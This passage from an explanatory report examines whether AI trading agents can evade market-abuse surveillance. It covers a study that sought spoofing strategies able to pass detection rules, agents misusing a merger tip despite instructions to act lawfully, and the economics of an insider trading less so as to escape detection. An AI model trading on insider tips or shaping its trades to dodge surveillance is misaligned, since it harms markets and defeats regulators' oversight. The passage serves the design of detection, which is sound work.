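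Nandi and colleagues tested evasion more directly by showing Claude Sonnet 5.5 the exact detection rules of their simulator and asking it for spoofing strategies that would raise no alerts. It refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead. The researchers tried only one model and one wording, and a search program or a person could still look for such strategies. An agent that refuses an explicit request might also still misuse a tip it comes across during ordinary work. Some agents in the merger-tip experiment misused a tip despite instructions to act lawfully.

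Knowing the rules can also reduce violations. In ordinary market-making tasks without any controls, Sonnet 5.5 accidentally traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. With a one-sentence reminder about conduct, it did so in 2 of 30. The same reminder made a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, trade less without clearly reducing its violations, which were already rare.

Published rules would be of limited use to an insider. An agent may know that FINRA reviews trades made before major news, but it still has to buy before the news to make money.

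### How surveillance could respond

An agent can adapt only to flags that it observes or can predict, so a regulator can keep its tests secret or change them. Nandi and colleagues trained a separate detector that the search program had not faced, and it caught all 2,400 sessions in which the program's strategies ran. That perfect score overstates the detector's ability, because the detector had learned from strategies of the same general kind. It also wrongly flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large legitimate market maker.

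Adding more tests also produces more false flags. If three independent tests each catch 30% of quiet insider trades and wrongly flag 5% of innocent ones, together they catch 66% of the insider trades and flag 14% of the innocent ones. If insider trades are rare, most of the extra flags would be false. Secret tests also make it harder for honest firms to check their own agents before regulators do.

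It is harder for an agent to avoid detection in account-level data than in prices and volumes. An agent can reduce its effect on the market, but its account still shows the profit from its trades before the news. To pass a test for unusual profit, it would have to earn less.

How much profit an insider loses by trading less to avoid detection depends on the test. In Kyle's model with fixed price impact λ, an insider who halves the profit-maximizing order keeps three quarters of the profit, so avoiding a test that catches only very large trades sacrifices little. Cutting the order to a tenth loses 81% of the profit. Regulators therefore gain most from tests that can detect small trades, although these also produce more false positives.

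If investigators find a suspicious agent, its training records could show whether it was avoiding detection or only keeping its costs down. Two agents might place identical orders, one because its reward penalized price impact and the other because its reward penalized alerts. Their trading would look the same in market data, but their reward formulas would show the difference, much as an agent's logs could show whether it had read the tip.
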